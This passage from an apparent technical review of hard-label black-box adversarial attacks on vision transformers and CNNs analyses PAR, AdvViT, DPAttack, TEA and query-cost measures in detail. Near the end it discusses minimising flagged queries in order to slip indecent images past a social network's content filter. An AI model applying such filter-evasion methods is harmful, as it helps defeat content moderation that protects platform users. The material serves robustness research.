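| Evolutionary Attack | 24.21 | 11.50 | 12.53 | 6.83 |
| SurFree | 15.88 | 9.79 | 12.27 | 6.08 |
| CAB | 18.69 | 6.19 | 11.20 | 4.73 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 65.81 | 14.55 | 35.13 | 8.92 |
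| Sign-OPT | 83.47 | 14.23 | 50.18 | 9.16 |

The Biased Boundary Attack, which draws smooth noise instead of independent values, found smaller perturbations than PAR alone on both models. PAR is more useful as a first stage for other attacks. It roughly halved the Boundary Attack's final perturbation on the ViT and reduced CAB's by two thirds.

The test conditions put HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues rounded the images before each query, as a real service might. Rounding can erase the small changes these attacks use to probe the boundary, but it has little effect on PAR, which restores whole patches to their original values. When run after PAR, HopSkipJumpAttack reduced the ViT median only from 15.10 to 14.55, so nearly all of the combined result came from PAR.

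### The gain is not specific to transformers

PAR removed 84% of the median starting noise on both ViT-S/16 and ResNet-101. Running it before another attack also helped on both models. By the median, CAB and the Evolutionary Attack gained more from it on the ViT, while the Boundary Attack, the Biased Boundary Attack and SurFree gained more on the CNN.

The CNN's advantage is clearer in the averages. With PAR, the Boundary Attack's average perturbation fell by 49% on ResNet-101, from 18.17 to 9.19, but by only 24% on ViT-S/16, from 36.53 to 27.81. All seven attacks show this pattern. The ViT's average after PAR is far above its median of 11.09, so the attack must have left very large perturbations on a minority of pictures.

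The results therefore support removing noise patch by patch as a first stage, but they don't support the idea that doing so exploits a weakness specific to ViTs. In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024) later found PAR far less effective on ViTs than on CNNs, with a median of 19.7 on DeiT-S and 4.5 on ResNet-50.

### Why CAB benefits so much

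CAB (Customized Adversarial Boundary) is a version of the Boundary Attack that learns from its current noise. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, draw the random change to the $i$-th image value from

$$\eta_i\sim\mathcal N(-\bar\eta_i,\ z_i^2)$$

where $z_i$ is the current noise in that value and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average of the random changes that have failed since the last success. CAB applies the changes only to the values with the most noise, and it shortens its steps after each success.

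In a patch that PAR has cleared, both $z_i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ are zero, so CAB never puts noise back there. The ordinary Boundary Attack instead spreads each sideways move equally over all pixel values. On ViT-S/16, PAR's median of 15.10 corresponds to about 2.5% of the squared starting noise. If the remaining noise occupies 2.5% of the picture, 97.5% of the squared length of each sideways move goes into areas that PAR has cleared.

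CAB then searches about 3,700 values instead of 150,528. By the break-even rule for subspaces, this helps if those values account for more than 2.5% of the squared gradient. That is plausible, because PAR left noise only where removing it had restored the correct label. But CAB can't find a smaller perturbation that requires changes in the cleared patches.

Shi, Han and Tian argue that random changes reduce the noise fastest when they are proportional to the current noise. Such changes do better than changes of the same average size everywhere, but they aren't optimal. Suppose the noise has only two values, 3 and 1. For a short step of fixed length, the expected reduction is proportional to about 2.0 if both values change by the same amount on average, 2.5 if the average changes are in the ratio 3 to 1, and 3.0 if only the first value changes. The argument also omits the requirement that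 the image stay misclassified.

Their second argument, which bears directly on PAR, is that a smaller starting perturbation should lead to a smaller final one, as long as a wrong label becomes more likely with distance from the original. Their proof treats a failed query as if it left no noise, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion. A bigger problem is that their analysis includes only the size of the perturbation. Two perturbations of the same size can lie near different parts of the boundary, and a search can get stuck at one but not the other. In fact, PAR made SurFree slightly worse on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photos, raising the median from 3.34 to 3.41.

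More recent work has continued to look for better starting points. Liu and colleagues argue that most label-only attacks neglect this stage. Their DPAttack, which builds on RayS, chooses a starting direction without any queries.

### How small should the patches get?

Shi and colleagues varied the largest and smallest patch sizes and gave the Boundary Attack whatever remained of 1,000 queries. These are the results for ViT-S/16, including tests that continued down to single pixels:

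| Patch width in pixels | Average queries used by PAR | Median $L_2$ size at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 112 to 56 | 17 | 10.35 |
| 56 to 28 | 50 | 9.67 |
| 56 to 14 | 121 | 9.17 |
| 56 to 7 | 247 | 8.62 |
| 28 to 7 | 290 | 9.01 |
| 14 to 7 | 449 | 9.17 |
| 56 to 1 | 831 | 8.97 |
| 7 to 1 | 970 | 24.93 |

Starting with small patches wastes queries on noise that PAR could have removed in larger blocks. Going down to single pixels is also inefficient, because each successful query removes very little. The exact settings matter less, however, since using 247 queries for PAR instead of 17 reduced the final median by only 17%.

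The query counts also show how much of the picture PAR could clear. It tests every noisy patch once at each size, and each failure produces four smaller patches to test in the next round. If there are $n_0$ patches at the largest size and $f_j$ failures in round $j$, a run with $J$ rounds takes

$$N=n_0+4\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{J-1})$$

queries. On ViT-S/16, the runs from 56 to 14 pixels took 121 queries and those from 56 to 7 took 247. The difference of 126 means that about 31.5 of the 256 patches of 14 pixels still contained noise.

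Applied to every size, and to VGG-19, a CNN from the same test, this gives:

| Patch width | Patches still noisy, ViT-S/16 | Patches still noisy, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 53% | 47% |
| 28 | 28% | 22% |
| 14 | 12% | 10% |

These shares are approximate, since some runs may have reached the limit of 1,000 queries. At every size, noise remained in slightly more patches for the ViT than for the CNN, the opposite of what we would expect if ViTs tolerated the removal of noise from more patches than CNNs do.

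### Query budgets

Shi and colleagues don't state a query budget for the main ImageNet results, including the medians of 15.10, 11.09 and 6.19. This makes PAR hard to compare with the other attacks, because PAR stops on its own (after about 250 queries in the patch-size test), while the others continue until the budget runs out.

The appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper describes one test in detail, on a small hybrid of a ResNet and a ViT. Of 1,000 queries, 50 were used to find the starting noise, 60 for PAR and 890 for the attack that followed. PAR reduced the average perturbation by about 40 in its 60 queries, slightly more than the reduction of about 38 that the Boundary Attack alone achieved in 950. The two together reduced it by about 42.

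The 50 starting queries don't fit the published algorithm, which doubles the noise with each query. Fifty doublings would make the noise about $10^{15}$ times as strong, so the test must have increased it more slowly or drawn several noisy pictures at each strength.

The total reductions in this test are within about 10% of those in the main results for the same model, which suggests that the main budget was also about 1,000 queries. But the patch-size test is evidence against this. With 1,000 queries and the same patch sizes, PAR followed by the Boundary Attack reached a median of 8.62 on ViT-S/16, compared with 11.09 in the main results. The two tests may have used different pictures.

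Another result raises doubts about how many pictures some of the medians are based on. Shi and colleagues say they selected 10,000, but on a hybrid model trained on ImageNet-21k, six different attacks all had a median of exactly 2.218 after PAR, which would be a remarkable coincidence over thousands of pictures. They also don't report how much their results vary between repeated runs.

### Small in total but visible

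PAR either removes all the noise from a patch or leaves it at full strength. On ViT-S/16, the median starting noise changes a typical pixel value by about 63 steps on the 0–255 scale. If 2.5% of the picture keeps noise this strong, the noisy area is equivalent to about 25 squares of 7 × 7 pixels, which would be easy to see. Noise of the same $L_2$ size spread over the whole picture would change each value by only about 10 steps.

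Zhou and colleagues criticise PAR for this, and their example pictures show clearly visible noise in a few patches. A second attack can reduce the remaining noise, which is another reason to use PAR as a first stage rather than on its own.

In targeted attacks, PAR starts from a picture of the target class, so it clears a patch by replacing it with a square of the original picture. The result is a collage of the two pictures. In tests on R26-S/32, the hybrid model from the sensitivity maps, PAR reduced the median distance from 152.3 to 39.8, while the Boundary Attack reached 52.6 and SurFree 57.8.

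### Gradual changes and a later hand-over

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, use a similar two-stage approach but change each patch gradually. Their attack, TEA, begins with a picture of the target class and first moves its smooth areas towards the original, while largely preserving its edges. Then it chooses patches of random size in areas where the two pictures still differ strongly. If $x'$ is the current picture and $x$ the original, it tests

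$$x'+\beta\,(x-x')\odot G\odot(1-M)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The weights $G$ are largest in the middle of the patch and fade towards its borders, so that the change doesn't create new edges. The mask $M$ protects edges in the target-class picture. After 25 failures in a row, TEA hands the picture over to CGBA-H, a version of CGBA for targeted attacks.

On a ViT, the hand-over came after 554 queries on average. These are the median $L_2$ sizes with and without the first stage:

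| Queries to the ViT | CGBA-H alone | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 38.5 |
| 2,500 | 32.6 | 28.1 |
| 5,000 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Swaminathan and Akgün write that TEA needs an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance by 60%. Their medians suggest slower progress, with a reduction of only about 40% on the ViT after 300 queries. They did not compare TEA with PAR.

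TEA's advantage had disappeared by 5,000 queries. Shi and colleagues' longest tests of PAR end at 3,000 queries, so it is unknown whether PAR's early advantage lasts any longer.

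## Searching in blocks and low frequencies

PAR either keeps the noise in a patch at full strength or removes it. AdvViT (Zhou et al., 2024), proposed as an improvement on PAR, keeps noise across the picture but smooths it within each patch. DPAttack (Liu et al., 2026) also shapes its starting noise block by block. Both attacks work well on ViTs, but it isn't clear whether this is because their blocks suit the model's patches or because smooth noise is easier to search.

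### How AdvViT builds its noise

AdvViT divides a 224 × 224 picture into 16 × 16 patches, the same ones that many ViTs use. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each colour channel of each patch, which rewrites the 256 values $P_{s,t}$ as the strengths of 256 wave patterns:

$$F(u,v)=\frac{2}{16}\,c(u)\,c(v)\sum_{s=0}^{15}\sum_{t=0}^{15}P_{s,t}\cos\frac{(2s+1)u\pi}{32}\cos\frac{(2t+1)v\pi}{32}$$

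Here $c(0)=1/\sqrt2$, and $c$ is 1 for every other frequency. (The published formula omits $c$, but the transform needs it to preserve $L_2$ sizes.) The pattern with $u=v=0$ brightens or darkens the whole patch evenly. A frequency of 1 makes one side brighter than the opposite side, and a frequency of 2 makes both edges brighter than the middle. AdvViT uses only the nine patterns in which $u$ and $v$ are 0, 1 or 2, so it searches 196 × 9 × 3 = 5,292 numbers instead of 150,528.

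The attack then multiplies the noise in each patch by a weight, which is the variance of the patch's pixel values divided by the largest variance of any patch. If a patch of smooth sky has a tenth of the largest variance, its noise is reduced to a tenth. People notice noise less in busy areas, so the weights help hide the perturbation. They also narrow the search further, because the attack barely changes smooth patches.

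Zhou and colleagues scale all the weights by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 4 after testing several values. But in their equations, $\alpha$ multiplies both the current direction and every random change to it, so it cancels out. The differences they measured between values of $\alpha$ must come from chance or from a detail of the program that is missing from the equations.

AdvViT first draws several random directions of this kind and keeps the one in which the decision boundary is nearest. It then improves that direction with Sign-OPT. A second version, AdvViT+, uses Sign-OPT+, a more efficient variant.

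SurFree had already combined block-wise wave patterns with stronger noise in detailed areas.

### Do nine patterns hold enough of the gradient?

The break-even condition for subspaces implies that AdvViT's restriction to 5,292 dimensions helps if they contain more than 3.5% of the squared gradient. If they contained 10%, the attack could estimate the gradient equally well with 2.8 times fewer queries, up to the limit that the subspace sets on the estimate's accuracy.

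Nobody has published this share for a ViT, and studies of whole-picture frequencies disagree. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) analysed perturbations of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The perturbations against ViT-B/16 spread over almost the entire spectrum, while those against ResNet-50 concentrated at low frequencies, so a low-frequency search should work better against CNNs. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found the reverse using an attack that shifts the phase of a picture's frequency components. The attack distorted mainly low frequencies on transformers and high frequencies on ResNet-50.

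Other results support searching low frequencies when attacking ViTs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found ViTs more resistant than CNNs to high-frequency perturbations. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) concluded that low and middle frequencies caused most of the harm to three transformers on CIFAR-10. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) concluded that high frequencies are less informative than low ones in the gradients of both a ViT and CNNs.

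These findings make a share above 3.5% plausible but don't establish it, because a perturbation's spectrum depends on the attack as well as the model. Low frequencies within blocks also differ from low frequencies of the whole picture, because AdvViT sets each patch independently, and the resulting jumps at patch borders contain high frequencies. Anyone with the model's weights could measure the share directly by transforming the model's gradients in the same way and adding up the squared coefficients.

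### AdvViT helps on transformers and hurts on CNNs

Zhou and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet pictures per model and counted a success if the perturbation's $L_2$ size was at most 5. They give a budget of 4,000 queries for their tuning tests, and the main results appear to use the same one. DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B are the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, and the Swin models come in three similar sizes:

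| Model | SurFree | Sign-OPT | AdvViT | Sign-OPT+ | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 68% | 24% | 67% | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 60% | 11% | 47% | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 59% | 21% | 48% | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 47% | 22% | 44% | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 51% | 16% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Swin-B | 50% | 18% | 34% | 31% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 | 74% | 85% | 66% | 82% | 75% |

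With 100 pictures, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. AdvViT+ clearly beat SurFree on DeiT-T and Swin-T, while its lead on DeiT-S could be partly chance. The two were level on DeiT-B and Swin-B, and SurFree was well ahead on Swin-S. But AdvViT+ had a smaller average perturbation on all six transformers, including Swin-S (7.3 against 10.4), because SurFree left very large perturbations on some pictures.

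AdvViT, which builds on Sign-OPT, had a higher success rate than Sign-OPT on every transformer but a lower one on the two CNNs, by 17 points on ResNet-50 and 19 on VGG-16. AdvViT+, which builds on Sign-OPT+, also did worse than Sign-OPT+ on both CNNs.

It is unclear what hurts AdvViT on CNNs, since smaller search spaces helped SimBA and ARS-OPT against them. The cause could be the jumps between AdvViT's blocks or its variance weights, but Zhou and colleagues tested the attack's parts separately only on transformers.

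### What the frequencies and weights contribute

On DeiT-S, the success rate rose from 13% when searching all frequencies to 63% when searching low frequencies in each patch, and to 72% with the weights added. The first increase may be partly due to a change of search method, because the all-frequency results are identical to those listed elsewhere for a version of Sign-OPT that searches DCT frequencies, whereas the complete attack uses Sign-OPT+.

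Sign-OPT's results on ResNet-50 are another reason to distrust the 13% baseline. The attack succeeded on 67% of pictures when it searched over pixels, but on only 26% when it searched over all DCT frequencies. These rates should be about equal, because a properly scaled DCT only rotates the space and Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation. The DCT version must therefore have differed in some other way.

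Sign-OPT+ on ordinary pixels is a fairer baseline:

| Model | Sign-OPT+ on pixels | Low frequencies in each patch | With variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 45% | 63% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Swin-B | 31% | 46% | 50% |

By this comparison, the low frequencies add 18 points on DeiT-S, not 50. They account for most of the gain on the DeiT models, but on Swin-T the whole gain comes from the weights.

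The experiments don't separate the effect of smooth noise from the effect of organising noise by patch. A suitable control would search the lowest 42 × 42 frequencies of the whole image in each colour channel. This would use 42 × 42 × 3 = 5,292 variables, the same number as AdvViT, but without blocks.

### Does the search patch have to match the model's patch?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when its patches are exactly the size of the model's. Their evidence is a test of AdvViT+ on DeiT-T with three patch sizes. They kept the number of frequencies per side at 3/16 of the patch width, but this gives a whole number only for 16-pixel patches:

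| Patch width | Average $L_2$ size | Median $L_2$ size | Frequencies per side at 3/16 | Numbers searched after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.65 | 3.05 | 1.5 | 2,352 or 9,408 |
| 16 | 3.18 | 2.47 | 3 | 5,292 |
| 20 | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3,267 or 5,808 |

The size of the search space therefore changed with the patch width. This matters because, in their tests with 16-pixel patches, using fewer frequencies generally gave smaller perturbations. With only one or two per side, though, the attack found no adversarial example for some pictures, so they chose three. They had thus tuned the number of frequencies for 16-pixel patches before comparing patch sizes.

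Another disadvantage of 20-pixel patches is that they don't fit evenly into 224 pixels. Eleven of them cover 220 pixels, and the table's last row is based on the assumption that the attack ignores the remaining 4-pixel strip.

The differences are also not large compared with the variation between runs. The main results list an average of 3.06 and a median of 2.22 for what appears to be the same attack and model as the middle row. The average differs from the middle row's by about a quarter of the gap between 8- and 16-pixel patches, and the median by over 40% of the corresponding gap.

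A cleaner test would keep 16-pixel patches but shift the attack's grid by 8 pixels in both directions. Another would use 32-pixel patches with six frequencies per side, which keeps the ratio of frequencies to pixels per side at 3/16 and the number of dimensions at 5,292.

Alignment does matter for the optimised patches that Gu and colleagues tested. On DeiT-T, moving a finished patch 16 pixels horizontally or vertically left it working on 28–29% of images, but moving it one pixel left it working on only about 2.5%. Such patches contain fine detail, which a one-pixel shift misaligns with the model's learned filters. AdvViT's finest waves repeat every 16 pixels, so the same shift changes them only slightly.

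Other results suggest that the blocks need not match the model's patches. AdvViT+ gained 17 points over Sign-OPT+ on Swin-T and 19 on Swin-B, even though Swin first cuts the picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. However, Swin later merges its patches, so some of its layers do work with 16-pixel squares. When Liu and colleagues tried blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels in DPAttack, ViT-B/32 was most vulnerable with blocks of 4, although its patches are 32 pixels wide.

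### DPAttack's start: noise with the picture's own statistics

DPAttack is a label-only attack for $L_\infty$ limits. Like RayS and ADBA, it changes every pixel value by the same amount $r$ and searches for the best combination of signs. It uses the original image to choose a mix of starting signs instead of starting with all plus signs.

It first converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and applies a DCT to each block. For every frequency $j$ in every channel, it calculates how much the strength $I_{z,j}$ varies across the picture's $Z$ blocks. It then draws random strengths $\xi_{z,j}$ with the same variance, turns them back into pixels and keeps only the signs:

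$$\sigma_j^2=\frac1Z\sum_{z=1}^{Z}(I_{z,j}-\mu_j)^2,\qquad \xi_{z,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_j^2),\qquad s=\operatorname{sign}\big(\operatorname{DCT}^{-1}(\xi)\big)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average strength. Low frequencies vary most in ordinary photos, so the result is mostly smooth within each block. Producing it takes no queries, but DPAttack generates one such direction for each of several block sizes and spends about 15 queries choosing between them. It then compares the winner with a pattern based on randomly coloured squares.

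Liu and colleagues justify this start by showing that models tend to be sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in photos. They added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 pictures and measured the rise in the classifier's loss. For ViT-B/32, the correlation between this rise and the variation in photos was 0.81 in the brightness channel and about 0.9 in the colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which the models were most sensitive. DPAttack still works well on ResNet-50, so it can't depend on a close match in that channel.

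Having coarse areas of different signs may matter more than the exact statistics. On ResNet-50, the boundary was at an average $r$ of 0.078 along DPAttack's starting direction, 0.091 along randomly coloured squares, and 0.35 or more with all plus signs.

The best frequencies to perturb, however, differ between models. Putting all the noise into ResNet-50's most sensitive frequency raised the success rate on that network by 8.5 points at 50 queries, but lowered it on the ViT by 21 points.

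### Flipping runs of equal signs

RayS and ADBA divide the list of signs into equal blocks, which can cut through areas where DPAttack's initial signs are all the same. DPAttack therefore divides the list only where the sign changes. It treats each unbroken stretch of equal signs, called a run, as one unit and flips groups of runs, starting with large groups. Like ADBA, it compares two flips at the same distance, but it also stores earlier successful directions.

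An ImageNet picture has about 20,000 runs with blocks 4 pixels wide, 11,000 with blocks of 8 and 6,000 with blocks of 16. If the list follows PyTorch's usual order, each run is a horizontal strip one pixel high in one colour channel. With 16-pixel blocks, the average strip is about 25 pixels long. It crosses from one model patch into another and covers only a small part of each, so this search isn't organised by patch either.

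Keeping runs whole makes the search smaller but can prevent it from reaching the best direction. In the earlier example with eight values, the label changes when

$$3\delta_1+2\delta_2+2\delta_3-\delta_4-2\delta_5-3\delta_6+3\delta_7+3\delta_8\ge0.7$$

Suppose the search starts from + + + − − + + +. The boundary is at 0.054, much nearer than the 0.1 for all plus signs. Only the sign of value 6 is wrong, but it belongs to the last run, and flipping the whole run moves the boundary back to 0.1. Flipping either of the other runs doesn't help. DPAttack can reach the minimum of 0.037 only by splitting a run, which it does as a last resort. Liu and colleagues never saw this happen on ImageNet.

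The published steps also begin by sorting the values by sign. Taken literally, this makes the first two groups all the minus runs and all the plus runs. Flipping either group gives all plus or all minus signs, so DPAttack would test the RayS start almost immediately. This would explain why the run-based search raised the success rate on the ViT from 52.5% to 70.5% when starting from Gaussian noise, even though such noise has hardly any long runs. However, the proofs describe groups of neighbouring runs instead.

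### What the theorems assume

Liu and colleagues support the design with five theorems, two of them about RayS. The more practical of these two states that RayS approaches the sign of the gradient if each round selects nearly the most influential block. They define a block's influence as the sum of its absolute gradient values, but the effect of a flip depends on the signed sum. If a block contains gradient values of 3 and −3, its influence is 6, yet flipping the perturbation's sign at both positions has no effect to first order.

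By the theorem about DPAttack's starting pattern, the pattern's signs agree with the gradient's on more than half the values, on average. The theorem assumes that the random strengths are positively correlated with a stand-in for the gradient, but DPAttack draws them without any information about the gradient's signs. For a given picture, a pattern and its exact opposite are therefore equally likely, so the average agreement is exactly one half. Matching the variances can strengthen the pattern's alignment with the gradient or its opposition to it, but can't favour alignment. The positive alignment measured in the experiments would need another cause, such as choosing between several directions by querying the model.

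According to another theorem, flipping runs improves agreement with the gradient at least as fast per query as flipping equal blocks. The proof assumes that the effects of flipping two neighbouring runs together cancel because the runs have opposite signs. But the effect of flipping each run depends on whether it agrees with the gradient. If neighbouring runs of three and two values are both entirely wrong, flipping them together corrects five values, while flipping only the longer one corrects three.

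The last theorem compares the number of flips needed to recover every sign. It divides the $d$ values of the gradient into $K$ blocks with constant signs, where block $k$ has $|B_k|$ values and touches $\gamma_k$ runs of the start. Up to constant factors, it gives

$$T_{\text{equal}}\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{d}{|B_k|},\qquad T_{\text{runs}}\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k$$

The bound for equal blocks counts the same flips repeatedly. For eight values, each in its own block, it gives 8 × 3 = 24 flips, but dividing the list into two, four and eight parts produces only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 blocks to flip. For $d$ single values, the bound grows like $d\log_2d$, while the actual number stays below $2d$.

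The bound for runs fails when a run covers several gradient blocks with different signs, because flipping the whole run cannot correct them all. This usually happens, because Liu and colleagues counted more than 50,000 gradient blocks per picture and at most about 20,000 runs. The support for DPAttack therefore comes from its experiments.

### The start helps early, the runs later

On ViT-B/32, with 500 queries and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, DPAttack's frequency-based start had a success rate of 75.5% when combined with ADBA's search, the same as starting from all plus signs. With the run-based search, the frequency-based start reached 85.5%.

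This doesn't mean that the start is useless on its own, because 500 queries are enough for ADBA to catch up. The next table compares ADBA with two versions of DPAttack on 200 pictures. Both use a fixed block size and choose between the frequency-based start and the coloured squares:

| Queries to ViT-B/32 | ADBA | DPAttack's start, equal blocks | DPAttack's start, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
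| 100 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 200 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| 300 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 74.5% |
| 500 | 75.5% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |

The start provides nearly all the advantage up to 100 queries, but by 300 queries it no longer helps without the run-based search. With 10,000 queries, both ADBA and DPAttack succeeded on every picture. ADBA needed a median of 186 queries and DPAttack needed 121, or 106 when it chose the block size separately for each picture.

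That version, with a separate block size for each picture, also did well on other transformers, but its gains weren't limited to them:

| Model | ADBA, 50 queries | DPAttack, 50 queries | ADBA, 500 queries | DPAttack, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 17.0% | 30.0% | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| DeiT-B | 4.5% | 18.5% | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 10.5% | 18.5% | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 55.0% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
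| Inception-v3 | 14.5% | 48.5% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| RegNet-X-8GF (a CNN) | 20.5% | 65.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a CNN) | 4.5% | 18.5% | 72.5% | 68.0% |

At 50 queries, three of the four CNNs gained far more than the transformers. At 500 queries the transformers gained more, partly because ADBA had already succeeded on most pictures for those three CNNs. Which kind of model appears to suit the attack therefore depends on the query budget. The gain also varies between transformers. Success at 50 queries rose from 7.5% to 39.5% on a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches, tested on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings.

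DPAttack is also effective under an $L_2$ limit of 5, which Zhou and colleagues also used. If every value changes by the same amount, each can change by only about 3 steps on the 0–255 scale. On ViT-B/32, DPAttack succeeded on 38.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 62.0% within 5,000, compared with 19.5% and 47.0% for SurFree. Liu and colleagues did not test AdvViT, and their $L_2$ tests did not include any of the transformers used to test it, so it is unknown whether DPAttack or AdvViT finds smaller $L_2$ perturbations on the same ViT.

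## Measuring query efficiency and comparing transformers with convolutional networks

Researchers usually average query counts over successful attacks only, which can make the better of two attacks look worse. Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 pictures, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Attack A succeeds only on the easy pictures, with 100 queries each. Attack B succeeds on all of them, with 80 queries for each easy picture and 1,000 for each hard one. B is better on every picture, but it averages (60 × 80 + 40 × 1,000)/100 = 448 queries, while A averages 100.

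### Averages, medians and success curves

Other summaries of the same results give different impressions:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 448 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 80 |
| Average queries on the 60 pictures both solve | 100 | 80 |
| Average, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,060 | 448 |
| Average, failures counted as 1,000 | 460 | 448 |

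The median ranks the attacks correctly here only because most of the pictures are easy. With 40 easy pictures and 60 hard ones, the medians would be 100 for A and 1,000 for B. Counting each failure as the full query budget, as Gupta and colleagues did for STROKE, removes the bias, but the size of the gap then depends on the budget.

A success curve avoids these problems by plotting the success rate, $\text{SR}(t)$, at every query budget $t$. B's curve reaches 60% at 80 queries and 100% at 1,000. A's reaches 60% at 100 queries and stays there, so it is never above B's. The average with failures counted as the budget $T_{\max}$ is the area above the curve:

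$$\sum_{t=0}^{T_{\max}-1}\big[1-\text{SR}(t)\big]$$

For B this is 80 + 0.4 × 920 = 448.

Krone and colleagues plotted such curves for RIBA and Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, RIBA was ahead at every budget. On Inception-v3, Square Attack was ahead at small budgets and RIBA at larger ones. They did not plot curves for the ViT, where they would be most useful because RIBA had a lower median but a higher average than Square Attack.

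Average and median perturbation sizes can also support opposite conclusions. When Zhou and colleagues ran SurFree, the average $L_2$ size was 14.8 on VGG-16 and 5.5 on DeiT-S, which suggests that the CNN is much harder to attack, but the medians were 1.8 and 3.8, which suggests the opposite. SurFree reached a size of 5 or less on 74 of 100 pictures for VGG-16, so the other 26 must have averaged at least 43. Those 26 pictures, on which the search had probably got stuck, dominate the average.

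Success curves are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same pictures, starting points and size limit throughout. The choice of pictures matters because attack success can vary widely between classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran one gradient attack on 50 pictures from each ImageNet class. Under this attack, ViT-L/16, a large ViT with 16-pixel patches, misclassified every picture of a "screen" but none of a "yellow lady's slipper", a kind of orchid.

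Pictures that a model misclassifies before any attack can also distort a comparison. Benz and colleagues counted these as successful attacks. At their smallest perturbation limit, 0.1/255, a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 44.9% of the pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 35.8%, so the ViT looked less robust. But without any attack, the ViT misclassified 20.8% and ResNet-50 7.0%. Among the pictures that each model had classified correctly, the attack caused errors on about 30% for the ViT and 31% for ResNet-50.

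### When some queries cost more than others

A query count gives every query equal weight, even when some are riskier for the attacker. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of someone trying to get indecent pictures past the filter on X, a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. Most label-only attacks get the original label, here "indecent", on about half of their queries, so if X suspends accounts after 10 violations, each account lasts for only about 20 queries.

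Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise a total cost

$$c\,N_{\text{original}}+N_{\text{other}}$$

where $N_{\text{original}}$ counts the queries that return the original label and $c$ is how many times as much each of them costs. Earlier "stealthy" attacks by Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr tried to minimise $N_{\text{original}}$ alone. According to Salmani and colleagues, one of these makes about a million other queries for every 100 that return the original label. The 100 would cost the attacker 10 accounts, but a million posts would use up the daily allowance of about 400.

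The first change is to bisection. The usual midpoint test returns the original label half the time. The adapted search tests a point much closer to the misclassified end, dividing the interval in the ratio 1 to $c$. If $c$ is 100 and the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, this test returns the original label with a probability of only 1/101. That answer counts 100 times as much as a misclassification, but it leaves an interval 101 times smaller. A misclassification removes about 1% of the interval.

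On average, each query in the adapted search costs 1.98 and yields 0.08 bits of information, by the formula for $H(p)$ given earlier. That is 24.7 per bit, about half the cost of bisection, where a midpoint query costs 50.5 and yields one bit. At $c=1{,}000$, the same calculation predicts that the adapted search costs 2.9 times less than bisection, and Salmani and colleagues measured a factor of about 2.5 on 100 pictures. Their split isn't quite the best, although they write that it minimises the expected cost. At $c=100$, testing a point 3.4% of the way along the interval would cost only 20.4 per bit.

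The second change applies to attacks that estimate the boundary's normal, such as HopSkipJumpAttack. These attacks query random points around a boundary point, and about half of the answers are the original label. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of these points away from the original picture, deeper into the region of wrong labels. If a share $p$ of the answers are then wrong labels, each wrong label gets a weight of $1-p$ and each original label gets $-p$. Apart from a factor of 2, HopSkipJumpAttack already produces these weights by subtracting the average answer, so only the deliberate shift is new.

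For a flat boundary in a space of many dimensions, the best shift maximises

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)\,\big[c-(c-1)p\big]},\qquad p=\Phi(z)$$

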